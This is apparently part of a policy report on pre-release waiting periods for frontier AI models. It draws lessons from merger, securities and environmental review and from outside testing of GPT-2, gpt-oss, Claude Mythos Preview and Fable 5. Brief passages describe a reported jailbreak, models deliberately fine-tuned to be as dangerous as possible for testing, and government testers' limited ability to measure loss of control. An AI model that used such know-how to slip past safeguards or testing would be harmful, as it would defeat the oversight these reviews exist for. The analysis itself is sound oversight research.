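A company that merges too soon, or never files, can owe up to $53,088 for each day of the violation. In January 2025 the FTC accused two oil companies, XCL and Verdun, of taking over much of the daily running of a third, EP Energy, before the waiting period had ended. The three agreed to pay $5.6 million. Edwards Lifesciences, which makes heart valves, bought a developer of a new type of valve without filing. A day later, it signed a deal to buy the only other developer with clinical trials under way. A court blocked the second purchase. Edwards and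 the seller in the first deal agreed to pay $12 million, which the FTC describes as the largest penalty ever for failing to file.

The same daily penalty would not deter a leading AI company. If it ignored a 60-day wait from the first day, it would owe at most about $3.2 million, while waiting would cost $10 million a day in the earlier example. At its August rate, Anthropic would bring in enough revenue to cover each day's penalty in about 26 seconds. A penalty for an AI company would have to be a share of its revenue or take away whatever it gained by starting early.

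Like XCL's offence, the violation that would be hardest to detect under Amodei's rule would take place inside a company that had formally given notice. The agencies learn of violations from news reports, competitors, customers, suppliers and sometimes the companies themselves. An AI regulator would depend more on employees, because few outsiders could tell which model had written a piece of research code.

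### What the studies found

Economists have had trouble showing that the securities rules improved share sales. Stigler's *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964) compared large new issues of industrial shares from 1923–28 with those from 1949–55. In both periods, buyers did worse than the market over the following five years, and Stigler concluded that regulation had brought them little benefit. Simon (1989) found that before the 1933 Act, buyers tended to overpay for shares that traded outside the New York Stock Exchange and came from companies with no record in the market. After the Act, they no longer did. Returns on these shares also became less scattered, which suggests that buyers could judge new shares better.

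Both studies compare periods that differed in many other ways, including a stock market crash. They also measure the effect of the whole Act, including its disclosure duties and lawsuits, so they cannot isolate the effect of the 20-day wait. Still, they suggest that such rules help most where buyers know least, which gives some support to concentrating AI review on new capabilities.

The evidence on mergers is much better because Congress changed who had to give notice. In 2001 it raised the main filing threshold from between $10 million and $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) compared deals that had just become exempt with deals that still required notice. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, and mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. The same mergers were legal before and after the change, so companies seem to have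 pursued deals they would have avoided if they had still had to give notice.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that an increase in mergers between competitors does not prove that customers were harmed. The objection was fair, and Wollmann later answered it for one industry in *How to Get Away with Merger*. The study covers about 4,000 ownership changes among American dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017, roughly half of which the companies had to report. Medicare, the public health insurer, sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete on quality.

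The FTC made the buyer sell clinics in nearly 90% of reported purchases that would have left very little local competition. It almost never did so for purchases exempt from reporting, even when they left a single owner. After exempt purchases that greatly reduced competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share who went to hospital rose by 4 points from 64%.

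Wollmann then used a model of the industry to estimate what would have happened if every purchase had required notice. The estimated benefit was about $2.1 billion and the government's extra cost was $10 million, not counting the companies' own costs. Even if each of the roughly 2,000 exempt purchases had cost $100,000 to report, the benefit would still have been ten times the total cost.

Companies also adjust their deals to stay under a threshold. A study of acquisitions that avoid review, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), found about 40% more deals than expected just below the filing threshold. Exempting small deals still saves money and time if they are mostly harmless, as *Stealth Mergers* (2024) explains. The study's finding strengthens the case against a single threshold for AI based on training compute.

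These results show that requiring notice and a waiting period can prevent harm that a ban alone does not. They come from a setting where the agency knew what a harmful deal looked like and could go to court to stop it.

### How far the comparison holds

| Feature | Share sales | Mergers | American AI rules, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard form | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert reviewer | SEC staff | Lawyers and economists at two agencies | Partly: CAISI and the National Security Agency |
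| Stop power | Refusal and stop orders after a hearing | Court injunction | Improvised, through export controls |
| Outsiders with money at stake | Investors and the banks that sell the shares | Customers, suppliers and rivals | Little formal role |
| Harm that money can repair | Mostly | Partly | Often not |

The merger form is useful because an official can calculate from fairly simple facts whether a deal needs attention. One common measure of how much a merger concentrates a market is twice the product of the two firms' market shares, in percent. If two of ten equal firms merge, the result is 2 × 10 × 10, or 200; if two of three equal firms merge, it is about 2,200. Nobody has a comparable calculation for the danger of an AI model, so an AI agency could not safely clear nine notices in ten after reading only the form.

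Notice forms go out of date. The agencies replaced their nearly 50-year-old merger form in February 2025 to get more information at the start, but a Texas court struck down the new form a year later. The questions on an AI form might need to change every few months, so Congress would have to give the agency clear authority to revise them.

Merger officials also get far more practice than an agency reviewing AI models would. In the earlier example, five AI companies sent the agency 26 models a year. If it requested more information about the same share of cases as merger officials do, it would make about one request every two years and learn very little. It would need to examine each model more thoroughly than merger officials examine each merger, which takes more staff per case, and CAISI has a small staff.

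AI rules differ most from merger law in the government's power to stop a company from going ahead. The government gave no hearing or public reasons when it intervened over Anthropic's models in June. Merger agencies have to convince a judge, and they sometimes fail. In 2025 the FTC sued to stop the investment firm GTCR from combining two makers of medical device coatings. The FTC lost, but GTCR sold part of one business in response to the suit. A regulator's review can therefore be useful even when a court can overrule the regulator.

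Outsiders contribute to both securities and merger review because they stand to lose money. A bank that sells shares with a misleading prospectus may have to compensate investors, so it checks the company's statements itself. Customers tell the merger agencies when they expect higher prices. Rivals complain too, but officials have learned to discount their complaints as self-interested. Amazon's report of a jailbreak in Anthropic's model shows that other companies can also find problems with AI. Hospitals, banks and cyber insurers would lose money in many attacks that used a dangerous model, but the federal review gives them no regular way to comment unless they are among the trusted partners.

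Securities and merger law can both reasonably let a company proceed if the government does not respond, because investors can later sue for their money and a court can still order a merged company to sell a business. Neither remedy would do much once a developer has published a model's weights, so an open-weight release should go ahead without a response only if testers have had access to the model and been testing it for the whole waiting period. A hosted model could reasonably go ahead by default.

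## What environmental review shows about public objection

Merger officials hear mostly from companies that stand to gain or lose money. By contrast, American environmental law lets almost anyone comment on a federal plan, and people the plan would harm can sue. Since 1970 this has brought in objectors whom officials would not have thought to consult, but it has also led to some reviews that took more than 13 years.

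### How a review works

President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on 1 January 1970. It applies to decisions by federal agencies, such as building a dam, licensing a pipeline or leasing public land. If a decision would significantly affect the environment, the agency must first write an environmental impact statement. The current text, the U.S. Congress's *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), requires the statement to cover the foreseeable effects, the alternatives and "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources". Congress added the word "Federal" in 2023. The older wording, which the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* preserves in a note, covered commitments of any resources. An AI law would need something like the older wording, because publishing a model's weights commits no federal resources.

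The agency begins by announcing that it will write a statement and asking for comments. Under government-wide rules that lasted from 1978 to 2025, it then published a draft and gave the public at least 45 days to respond. It answered the comments in a final statement. It could not make its decision until the later of 90 days after the draft was published or 30 days after the final statement was. Opponents could then ask a court to set the decision aside.

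Most decisions don't need a full statement. If an agency is unsure how serious the effects will be, it writes a shorter environmental assessment, and many routine actions need neither. In *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body that advises agencies on the Act, estimates that about 99% of reviews take these shorter routes.

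NEPA lets an agency knowingly make a harmful choice, such as building a road that will destroy a wetland, provided it has studied the damage and considered the alternatives. The Supreme Court has called the Act a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition*, 2025). The agency that wants the road usually writes the environmental impact statement itself, much as an AI company assesses the risks of its own model.

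### Review after the decision

The Makah, a tribe in Washington State, hunted grey whales for about 1,500 years but stopped in the 1920s, when commercial whaling had nearly wiped the whales out. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed a contract with the tribe, promising to ask the International Whaling Commission for a whaling quota. NOAA agreed to write an environmental assessment only in July 1997, after a lawyer for two animal protection groups had complained. It published a draft 28 days later. It finished the assessment on 17 October, four days after signing a second contract with the tribe and one day before the commission met. It found that the hunt would have no significant impact.

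In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the environmental assessment had come too late. Once NOAA had signed the first contract, an unfavourable finding might have put the agency in breach, so it had a strong reason not to make one. The judges worried that the outcome of even a new assessment would be decided in advance, but they ordered one anyway and suspended the agreement with the tribe.

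Judge Andrew Kleinfeld argued in dissent that NOAA had not yet done anything irreversible, because it still had to issue further rules before anyone could hunt. He thought it wasteful to write 200 pages about a hunt that the commission might never allow. He also warned that if judges treat a written preference as evidence of bias, officials will express their preferences through "winks and nods". His point about waste applies to AI too, since a developer that had to file a full risk assessment for every training run it considered would write many about models it never trained.

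Under the Ninth Circuit's more precise test in *Conner v. Burford* (1988), review has to happen before the government gives up its power to refuse. The government had sold more than 700 oil and gas leases in two Montana national forests, reasoning that selling a lease does no harm in itself. Some leases barred the holder from using the surface without further approval. Others let the government set reasonable conditions on drilling but not refuse it. The court required a full environmental impact statement before the sale only for the second kind. An appeals court in Washington, D.C., had taken a similar view in 1983, according to the National Academies.

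For AI, this suggests that the right time for review depends on whether a regulator can block the release and internal use of a finished model. A regulator with that power can wait until there is a model to test. Otherwise, the start of training may be the last point at which an objection could change anything.

Private promises, such as a launch date given to customers or a computing contract the developer cannot cancel, can have the same effect as NOAA's contract. The judges in *Metcalf* pointed out that NOAA could have made its promise conditional on the assessment. AI developers could likewise make their contracts conditional on the outcome of a review, and they would risk little by doing so if they expected to pass.

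### The Endangered Species Act standstill

Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act comes closer to a waiting period. An agency whose project may harm a protected species has to consult the government's wildlife experts. During the consultation, section 7(d) bars the agency and any company seeking a permit from making an irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources that would rule out less harmful alternatives. Other work may continue. The consultation normally has to end within 90 days. If a company is waiting for a permit, officials need its consent to extend the consultation to 150 days or more.

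Congress added this standstill in 1978. Earlier that year, the Supreme Court had stopped the Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish, the snail darter, although the government had spent more than $100 million and nearly finished the dam. In 1979 Congress exempted the dam from the law, and the government completed it. The money already spent had created pressure to finish the dam despite a clear legal ban and the Court's ruling. Section 7(d) bars agencies from using the consultation period to build up that kind of pressure.

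The standstill works partly because the same Act prohibits agencies, apart from rare exemptions, from taking actions likely to jeopardise a species' survival. The experts' opinion can therefore constrain an agency in a way that an environmental impact statement may not. In *Conner*, the court also required the experts to consider the drilling that would follow the leases. The trial judge had feared that a series of small steps would end up "chipping away" at the animals' habitat. A regulator that reviewed each small update to an AI model separately would also risk missing the updates' combined effect.

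An AI standstill written this way would let a developer test and repair a new model during the wait, and probably offer it to customers through its own servers. The developer could not publish the weights or use the model to build its successor. Amodei's rule is narrower because it covers only building the successor. A general ban on irreversible commitments would also cover steps that nobody had thought to list, but lawyers would argue about which steps qualify.

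### How long reviews take

CEQ counted 1,903 final statements between 2010 and 2024, and measured the time from the first notice to the final statement:

| Final statements published | Median time | Finished within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–16 | 3.5 years | 21% |
| 2017–20 | 3.1 years | 27% |
| 2021–24 | 2.4 years | 39% |
| 2024 alone | 2.2 years | 41% |

These figures include periods when nobody was working on the statement, perhaps because the plan had changed or the money had run out. A few statements took far longer than the median, including 15 that took between 13 and 14 years.

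The compulsory 30-day wait rarely delayed agencies. They typically took 2.8 months between the final statement and the decision, and CEQ concluded that something other than its rules was causing the delay. Writing the statement is the slow part, and it has no natural end because an agency can always study one more effect.

A 2.2-year review would be too slow for AI development. If a frontier model leads the field for six months, the review would last longer than four such leads in a row. Even environmental assessments, a shorter kind of review, took the Department of Transportation 9.6 months on average, counting those it began and finished between 2021 and 2023.

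### Who sues, and who wins

Lawsuits are rare across the government as a whole. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) estimated that opponents challenge about one in 450 decisions. Lawsuits are much more common for large projects. Opponents sued before construction over 28% of the big transport and energy projects that completed a full environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018. The rate was highest for solar power, at nearly two thirds, so people have often used an environmental law against clean energy. A broad right to object to AI models could likewise delay safer models as easily as dangerous ones.

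Challengers usually lose. *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), by the Breakthrough Institute, which wants faster permits, found that agencies won about 80% of appeals decided between 2013 and 2022. The Supreme Court has never ruled for a challenger, according to the Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The appeals that the Breakthrough Institute studied ended an average of 4.2 years after the environmental review was published. Projects can often go ahead during a case, so they are not necessarily delayed by 4.2 years, but investors may not want to pay for construction that a judge could still stop.

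Agencies have tried to protect themselves by writing longer statements. The median reached 490 pages in 2016, compared with a historical median of 397, according to the R Street Institute (2021). The institute also found that agencies that spent longer on their documents tended to do better in court, and that opponents were 1.4 times as likely to sue the relatively quick Forest Service as other agencies. This is only a correlation, and many of the Forest Service's logging decisions would be controversial however long its reviews took. Still, rushing a review can cause delays longer than the time it saves.

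People disagree about how much of the delay to blame on review. In *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen*, Driggs, Thomas and Granier cite an Alaskan gold mine that started producing 17 years late because of reviews and lawsuits. Driggs and Thomas have represented a mining association. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends regulation, finds that review is rarely the main cause of delay. Both could be right, because a process that is usually tolerable can still be disastrous in a few cases.

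### Whether objections change anything

Ruple and Capone (2016) compared companies' original proposals for oil and gas projects in the mountain West with the versions the government approved. The approved versions generally did less environmental harm. This is encouraging, but companies may ask for more than they expect to get. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of public comments from that of bargaining between the company and the agency.

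NOAA's second contract with the Makah confined hunting to the open Pacific, apparently to spare the few whales that spend the summer near the coast. NOAA added this restriction after the complaint and the draft assessment, so even a review that came too late to be impartial may have improved the plan.

A large number of comments may have no effect on a decision. CEQ received about 108,385 submissions when it withdrew its government-wide rules in 2025 (*Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, 2026). About 90,000 were form letters, and none of the submissions changed its decision. CEQ had concluded that it no longer had the legal authority to bind other agencies, and more letters could not have restored it. The withdrawal also took effect 15 days after the comment period closed, almost nine months before CEQ published its response. An AI agency would probably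 learn more from one hospital engineer who knew which machines could not be updated than from 90,000 identical letters.

### What is left of the waiting periods

The process has become much weaker since 2023. That year Congress set deadlines of two years for a statement and one year for an assessment. It also limited statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, excluding appendices. An agency can extend a deadline, but a project's sponsor can ask a court to enforce it. Since July 2025 a sponsor can also pay 125% of the expected cost of the review to get a statement within a year or an assessment within 180 days.

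CEQ's rules stopped applying on 11 April 2025, after President Trump revoked the order they were based on. CEQ finalized the withdrawal on 8 January 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), each agency now mainly follows its own procedures, and Congress is interested in changing the Act again.

| Time limit | Source | Position after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 45 days to comment on a draft | CEQ's rules | No longer a government-wide requirement |
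| No decision until 90 days after the draft and 30 days after the final statement | CEQ's rules | No longer a government-wide requirement |
| Two years for a statement, one year for an assessment | NEPA, since 2023 | In force, but it limits the agency and makes nobody wait |
| No irreversible commitments during consultation | Endangered Species Act | In force |

NEPA itself has never contained a waiting period. It still requires an agency to ask for public comment when it announces an environmental impact statement, but it does not mention a draft. An agency may keep a 30-day wait in its own procedures, and other laws may require one for particular projects. The standstill for endangered species survived because Congress wrote it into a statute. If Congress wants a waiting period for AI to outlast a change of president, it should put that in a statute too.

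The Supreme Court weakened environmental review on 29 May 2025. Environmental groups and a Colorado county had challenged the approval of an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). The Court ruled 8–0 that judges must give agencies "substantial deference" over what an environmental impact statement covers. It also ruled that the agency did not have to study the effects of other projects separate in time or place from the railway, such as the oil wells the railway would serve. In its guidance of September 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to consider only the "proposed action at hand", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026).

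This would be a poor rule for AI, because much of the harm from internal use or open weights would come later, through other models or other people. A judge who followed the Court's reasoning about the railway might attribute that harm to someone else's project. An AI statute should therefore explicitly require developers to assess these later effects.

According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, the Court also held that an approval can stay in force while the agency redoes a faulty review. This makes *Metcalf* less useful to objectors, because the agency is then once again studying something it has already decided to do.

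### Objectors nobody expected

The plaintiffs in *Metcalf* included a Republican congressman, several animal protection groups, a boat charter company and a member of the Makah. No official would have put all of them on a list of experts. A public notice about an AI model might similarly reach the sole maintainer of an obscure but widely used program.

The threat of a lawsuit makes a notice harder to ignore, even though challengers usually lose. NOAA had worked on the whaling plan for two years without an assessment, and promised one within about two months of the lawyer's letter. Agencies also have to write down their reasons when they expect a judge to read them.

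This has been very hard on the Makah. In 2000 the judges expected the new assessment to cause only a "modest delay", and the tribe's lawyer called the ruling "a temporary glitch in the road", according to ICT's *Court of Appeals Suspends Makah Whaling*. NOAA then wrote another assessment, which opponents challenged in the Ninth Circuit case *Anderson v. Evans*. The court found that substantial questions remained and that the tribe also had to comply with a law protecting marine mammals.

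The tribe asked for a waiver from that law in February 2005. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Makah Tribal Whale Hunt*, officials published a draft statement in 2008, abandoned it in 2012, published another in 2015 and completed the final version in November 2023. They granted the waiver in June 2024. In March 2025, nearly 25 years after the "modest delay" began, the tribe applied for a hunting permit. New research and the second law explain part of the delay, but for most of that time NEPA set no deadline for finishing the statement.

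A few long lawsuits can greatly lengthen the average wait. Suppose an AI law set a 60-day wait, objectors sued over 28% of notices, and a court froze the step for two years in a quarter of those cases. Although 93% of developers would wait only 60 days, the average wait would rise to 111 days. If a judge instead had 30 days to decide whether to extend the wait, lawsuits would add about 8 days on average, not counting any extensions the judge granted.

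### Who could object to a training run

Nobody could use NEPA to challenge an ordinary private training run today, because the Act excludes projects with little federal money or control. Even if Congress passed a similar law for AI, an objector would need standing to sue in federal court. Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant has caused, or is about to cause, and that the court could remedy.

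In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court explained that someone living next to the site of a proposed dam can sue over a missing environmental statement without proving that the statement would have stopped the dam, but someone at the other end of the country cannot. Strong disagreement with a decision does not give a person the right to sue either. In 2024 the Court unanimously held that doctors who opposed an abortion drug could not sue the Food and Drug Administration for relaxing the rules on it, according to NAAG's *Supreme Court Report, Volume 31, Issue 15* (2024).

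| Possible objector to a training run | Injury | Likely standing |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of the data centre | Noise, polluted air | Good, but the injury has nothing to do with what the model can do |
| Company that the developer's agents attacked before | Another attack | Possible, if the developer plans similar tests |
| Hospital with vulnerable software | An attack using the model | Weak before training, stronger once testers find that the model can break in |
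| Rival developer | Lost customers | Possible, though a judge may doubt its motives |
| Person who fears that AI will kill everyone | Death, along with everyone else | Poor, because courts want an injury that is specific and close at hand |

The neighbour has the best chance of getting into court but may know nothing about AI. The person worried about extinction describes by far the greatest harm, but a judge would probably dismiss the case without deciding whether the worry was justified. Standing also tends to become easier to show as release approaches and possible victims become easier to identify, but *Metcalf* shows why objections need to come early.

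Congress cannot let everyone sue in federal court, because the Supreme Court reads the Constitution as requiring a real injury. But it can give people a right to information, and being denied that information can count as an injury. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court let voters sue for political spending records that they said a statute entitled them to. A similar law might let outsiders sue a developer that failed to publish a notice, but not one that published an honest notice of a dangerous run. State courts can let more people sue, because the federal limits on standing do not bind them.

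It would be more reliable to let a public official object on everyone's behalf. Congress could authorise that official, or the state attorneys general, to ask a judge to extend a waiting period, much as the merger agencies ask a judge to stop a merger. Anyone could send the official evidence, including people without standing to sue. The judge should have a short deadline, and during the wait the developer should be free to do anything it could later undo.

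## What outsiders found when they were given time

Before extending a waiting period, a judge would want evidence that something is wrong with the AI model. Developers have given outsiders time to look for it since at least 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. This time prevents harm only if someone finds the flaw, the people in charge believe the finding, and one of them can act on it. Outsiders have found many flaws, but their findings have seldom changed when or how a developer released a model.

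### GPT-2, from February to November 2019

OpenAI worried that people would misuse GPT-2, for example to write disinformation, so it published a small version first and held back the larger ones. The versions differed in their number of parameters, or weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's 2019 report on the experiment, explains that the gaps between releases gave it time to study the risks and benefits of each larger version.

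| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text to readers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from Cornell University, one of four partners that OpenAI allowed to study the largest GPT-2 model before publication. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it, and the University of Oregon examined its biases. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone had trained the model further.

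In August, Cornell researchers reported that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped select the GPT-2 samples. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious. By November, the researchers had found that the largest model's text was only slightly more credible than that of the version already public, which made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest model.

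Middlebury's researchers used four ideologies as examples to show that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI published the full model anyway and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This finding was mildly reassuring, but it was based on smaller versions of the model, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

Nobody found a good way to recognise machine-written text during the nine months. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, but the company thought a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If 1 in 100 articles is machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine text, then out of 10,000 articles it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. More than four fifths of the flagged articles would be written by people. At 99.9% accuracy,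 that share would fall to about 9%.

Meanwhile, other people were building the model that OpenAI was withholding. By August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a student at the Technical University of Munich announced that he would publish his copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He evidently did not publish it, because OpenAI knew of no public model of that size in August.

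A team at Brown University then published a copy with 1.5 billion parameters before OpenAI released the original. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, pointed out that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being difficult to replicate. OpenAI kept to its schedule after the copy was public, partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. It had said in August that a partner's finding might still change its plan, but none did.

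A leak can also end a staged release early. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access before publishing the weights. Somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### OpenAI's open-weight models of 2025

OpenAI had planned to publish the weights of another language model by the end of June 2025, but it postponed the release twice and did not publish them until 5 August. Sam Altman, its chief executive, first delayed the release until later in the summer because researchers had made unexpected progress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. In July, a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again to allow more safety tests, and this delay lasted about three weeks. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his explanation that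 weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out.

OpenAI's staff tested the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, by making versions that were as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed that a well-funded attacker would do the same. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that even these versions did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities. None of the models tested could complete any of five simulated attacks on a computer network.

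OpenAI also asked how much danger gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. Two Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out partway through the tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they were competitive with the deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss on biology tests, so publishing gpt-oss seemed to add little risk.

This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but it can make a model seem safer after a wait only because competitors have published similar ones in the meantime. Small increases also add up. If five developers in turn each publish a model that scores 3 points higher than the previous best on a test of dangerous knowledge, each can fairly call its own contribution small, but the best public score has risen by 15 points.

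Three outside reviewers examined OpenAI's methods: METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, 17 of which came from METR (2025), and OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR initially received a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from tests on an older model. SecureBio had more direct access and tested gpt-oss itself. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

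The review improved the evidence. One biology test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran it on all the models. OpenAI also added a test with unpublished questions, updated another on virology and explained its assumptions about attackers more clearly. None of this changed the conclusion, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. The case is good evidence that outsiders can improve tests in a few weeks, but it leaves open whether OpenAI would have held the model back after a bad result.

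### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic used staged release in 2026 mainly to help defenders repair other software. On 7 April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of partners through Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, according to Fortune (2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million for open-source security groups.

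After a month, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies had programmers who knew the code and could change it, so they could use early access to fix flaws quickly.

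On 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By then, defenders had had Mythos Preview for 63 days, slightly longer than the shortest wait Amodei now recommends.

Volunteers who maintain open-source programs made much slower progress. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects and keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find. The security mailing list Openwall (2026) has the ledger's figures for May. For November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

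| Open-source flaws in Anthropic's ledger | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,083 |
| Of these, marked fixed | 97 | 217 |
| Share marked fixed | 6.1% | 4.3% |

When Fable 5 came out, maintainers had probably not yet fixed most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The ledger gained 120 fixes in the 164 days between the two dates in the table. At that rate, maintainers would complete about 66 fixes during a 90-day wait, and repairing the other 4,866 flaws would take 18 years. Some maintainers may also hold a fix until a convenient release.

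The count understates what Glasswing achieved. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without the fixes appearing in the ledger. Some of the reported flaws may also prove harmless. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, so the unrepaired flaws had not yet led to many known attacks.

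Part of the delay came before maintainers received anything. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, or 17%. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human review as the bottleneck. From early September to early November, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. A longer wait would help only if people reviewed and repaired flaws faster than the models found new ones.

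### What testers could see

Under their agreements of May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI give CAISI models with few or no guardrails, which helps testers measure what a model can do without first overcoming its refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted similar terms in 2024. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that CAISI also oversees a task force, TRAINS, with experts from defence, energy, homeland security and health agencies. The government did not disclose the details of the agreements, so outsiders cannot tell how many days of testing they guarantee.

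By mid-September 2026, CAISI had published at least four assessments of Chinese models, covering DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It tests American models under confidential agreements, so the published assessments understate its work. Confidentiality also hides some successes, because if a developer fixes a flaw before launch, the public may see only that the model was released on time.

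OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day. CAISI had used early access to learn how the product worked, then found the flaws in the released version. Britain's AI Security Institute also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI could make repairs quickly because it hosted the products.

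METR's experience with OpenAI shows how much access can vary. METR gave the company an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the public release. For a later investigation into how OpenAI's agents had behaved, METR planned only two days on the company's premises, but OpenAI invited it back twice because the initial data were too limited.

| Model | Outsider | When the outsider worked or reported | What the outsider had | Known effect on release |
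|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | METR | Before release, with 14 business days for changes | Draft paper, data descriptions, results from an older model | Better tests, same decision |
| GPT-5 | METR | Interim report six days before release | The model and assurances from OpenAI | None |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Finished 22 days after release | Published weights | None, because it finished too late |
| Kimi K3 | CAISI and the British institute | Reported four days before the planned release of the weights | A hosted model that allowed only some tests | None |
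| Fable 5 | Amazon | Officials acted three days after release | Not disclosed | Off the market for less than three weeks |

Fable 5 is the clearest case in which an outsider's finding changed what the public could use. Sexton cites a Wall Street Journal report that talks between Amazon's chief executive and officials led to the crackdown. A less prominent researcher with the same evidence might not have reached anyone able to act so quickly.

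### Too many models for the testers

CAISI's annual budget of about $15 million is less than a sixth of the value of the credits Anthropic promised for Glasswing alone. But the larger budget Sexton wants would not immediately remove every limit, as Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology explains in a commentary on OpenAI's proposed federal law. She expects the main constraints to be experts' pay and secure computers for classified work, because running tests costs much less than training a model.

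OpenAI's proposal would make CAISI test the most capable models before public release, but CAISI could not block their release. If it missed a deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this would weaken the requirement most when CAISI was busy. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

For example, suppose CAISI had two teams that each needed 22 days to test a model, the time it took to finish assessing GLM-5.2 after release. They could test 33 models a year, more than the 26 in the earlier example of five companies that make frequent updates. But if three models arrived on the same day, the third would have to wait for a free team, and its results would not be ready until day 44. Under a 30-day deadline, its developer could release it two weeks before testing finished.

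A 60-day wait would give the teams enough time for all three models. Doubling the number of teams would also solve the problem without making developers wait longer. An agency therefore needs some spare capacity, even though its testers will sometimes have little to do. Khan notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government might be able to test their models itself faster than it could build a new industry of licensed auditors.

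More staff and more time won't help much where nobody knows what to measure. Khan points out that testers have no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or the risk of losing control of a model. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop such measures with the companies. The companies' knowledge would be useful, but Khan wants the agency to make the final decisions about the tests, because whoever designs them largely decides what counts as dangerous.

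### Finding a flaw, being believed and being able to act

Suppose testers find 80% of serious flaws in time, the people in charge believe 80% of those findings, and they can act on 80% of the findings they believe. The process then stops about 51% of serious flaws. A longer wait that let testers find every serious flaw would raise that to only 64%.

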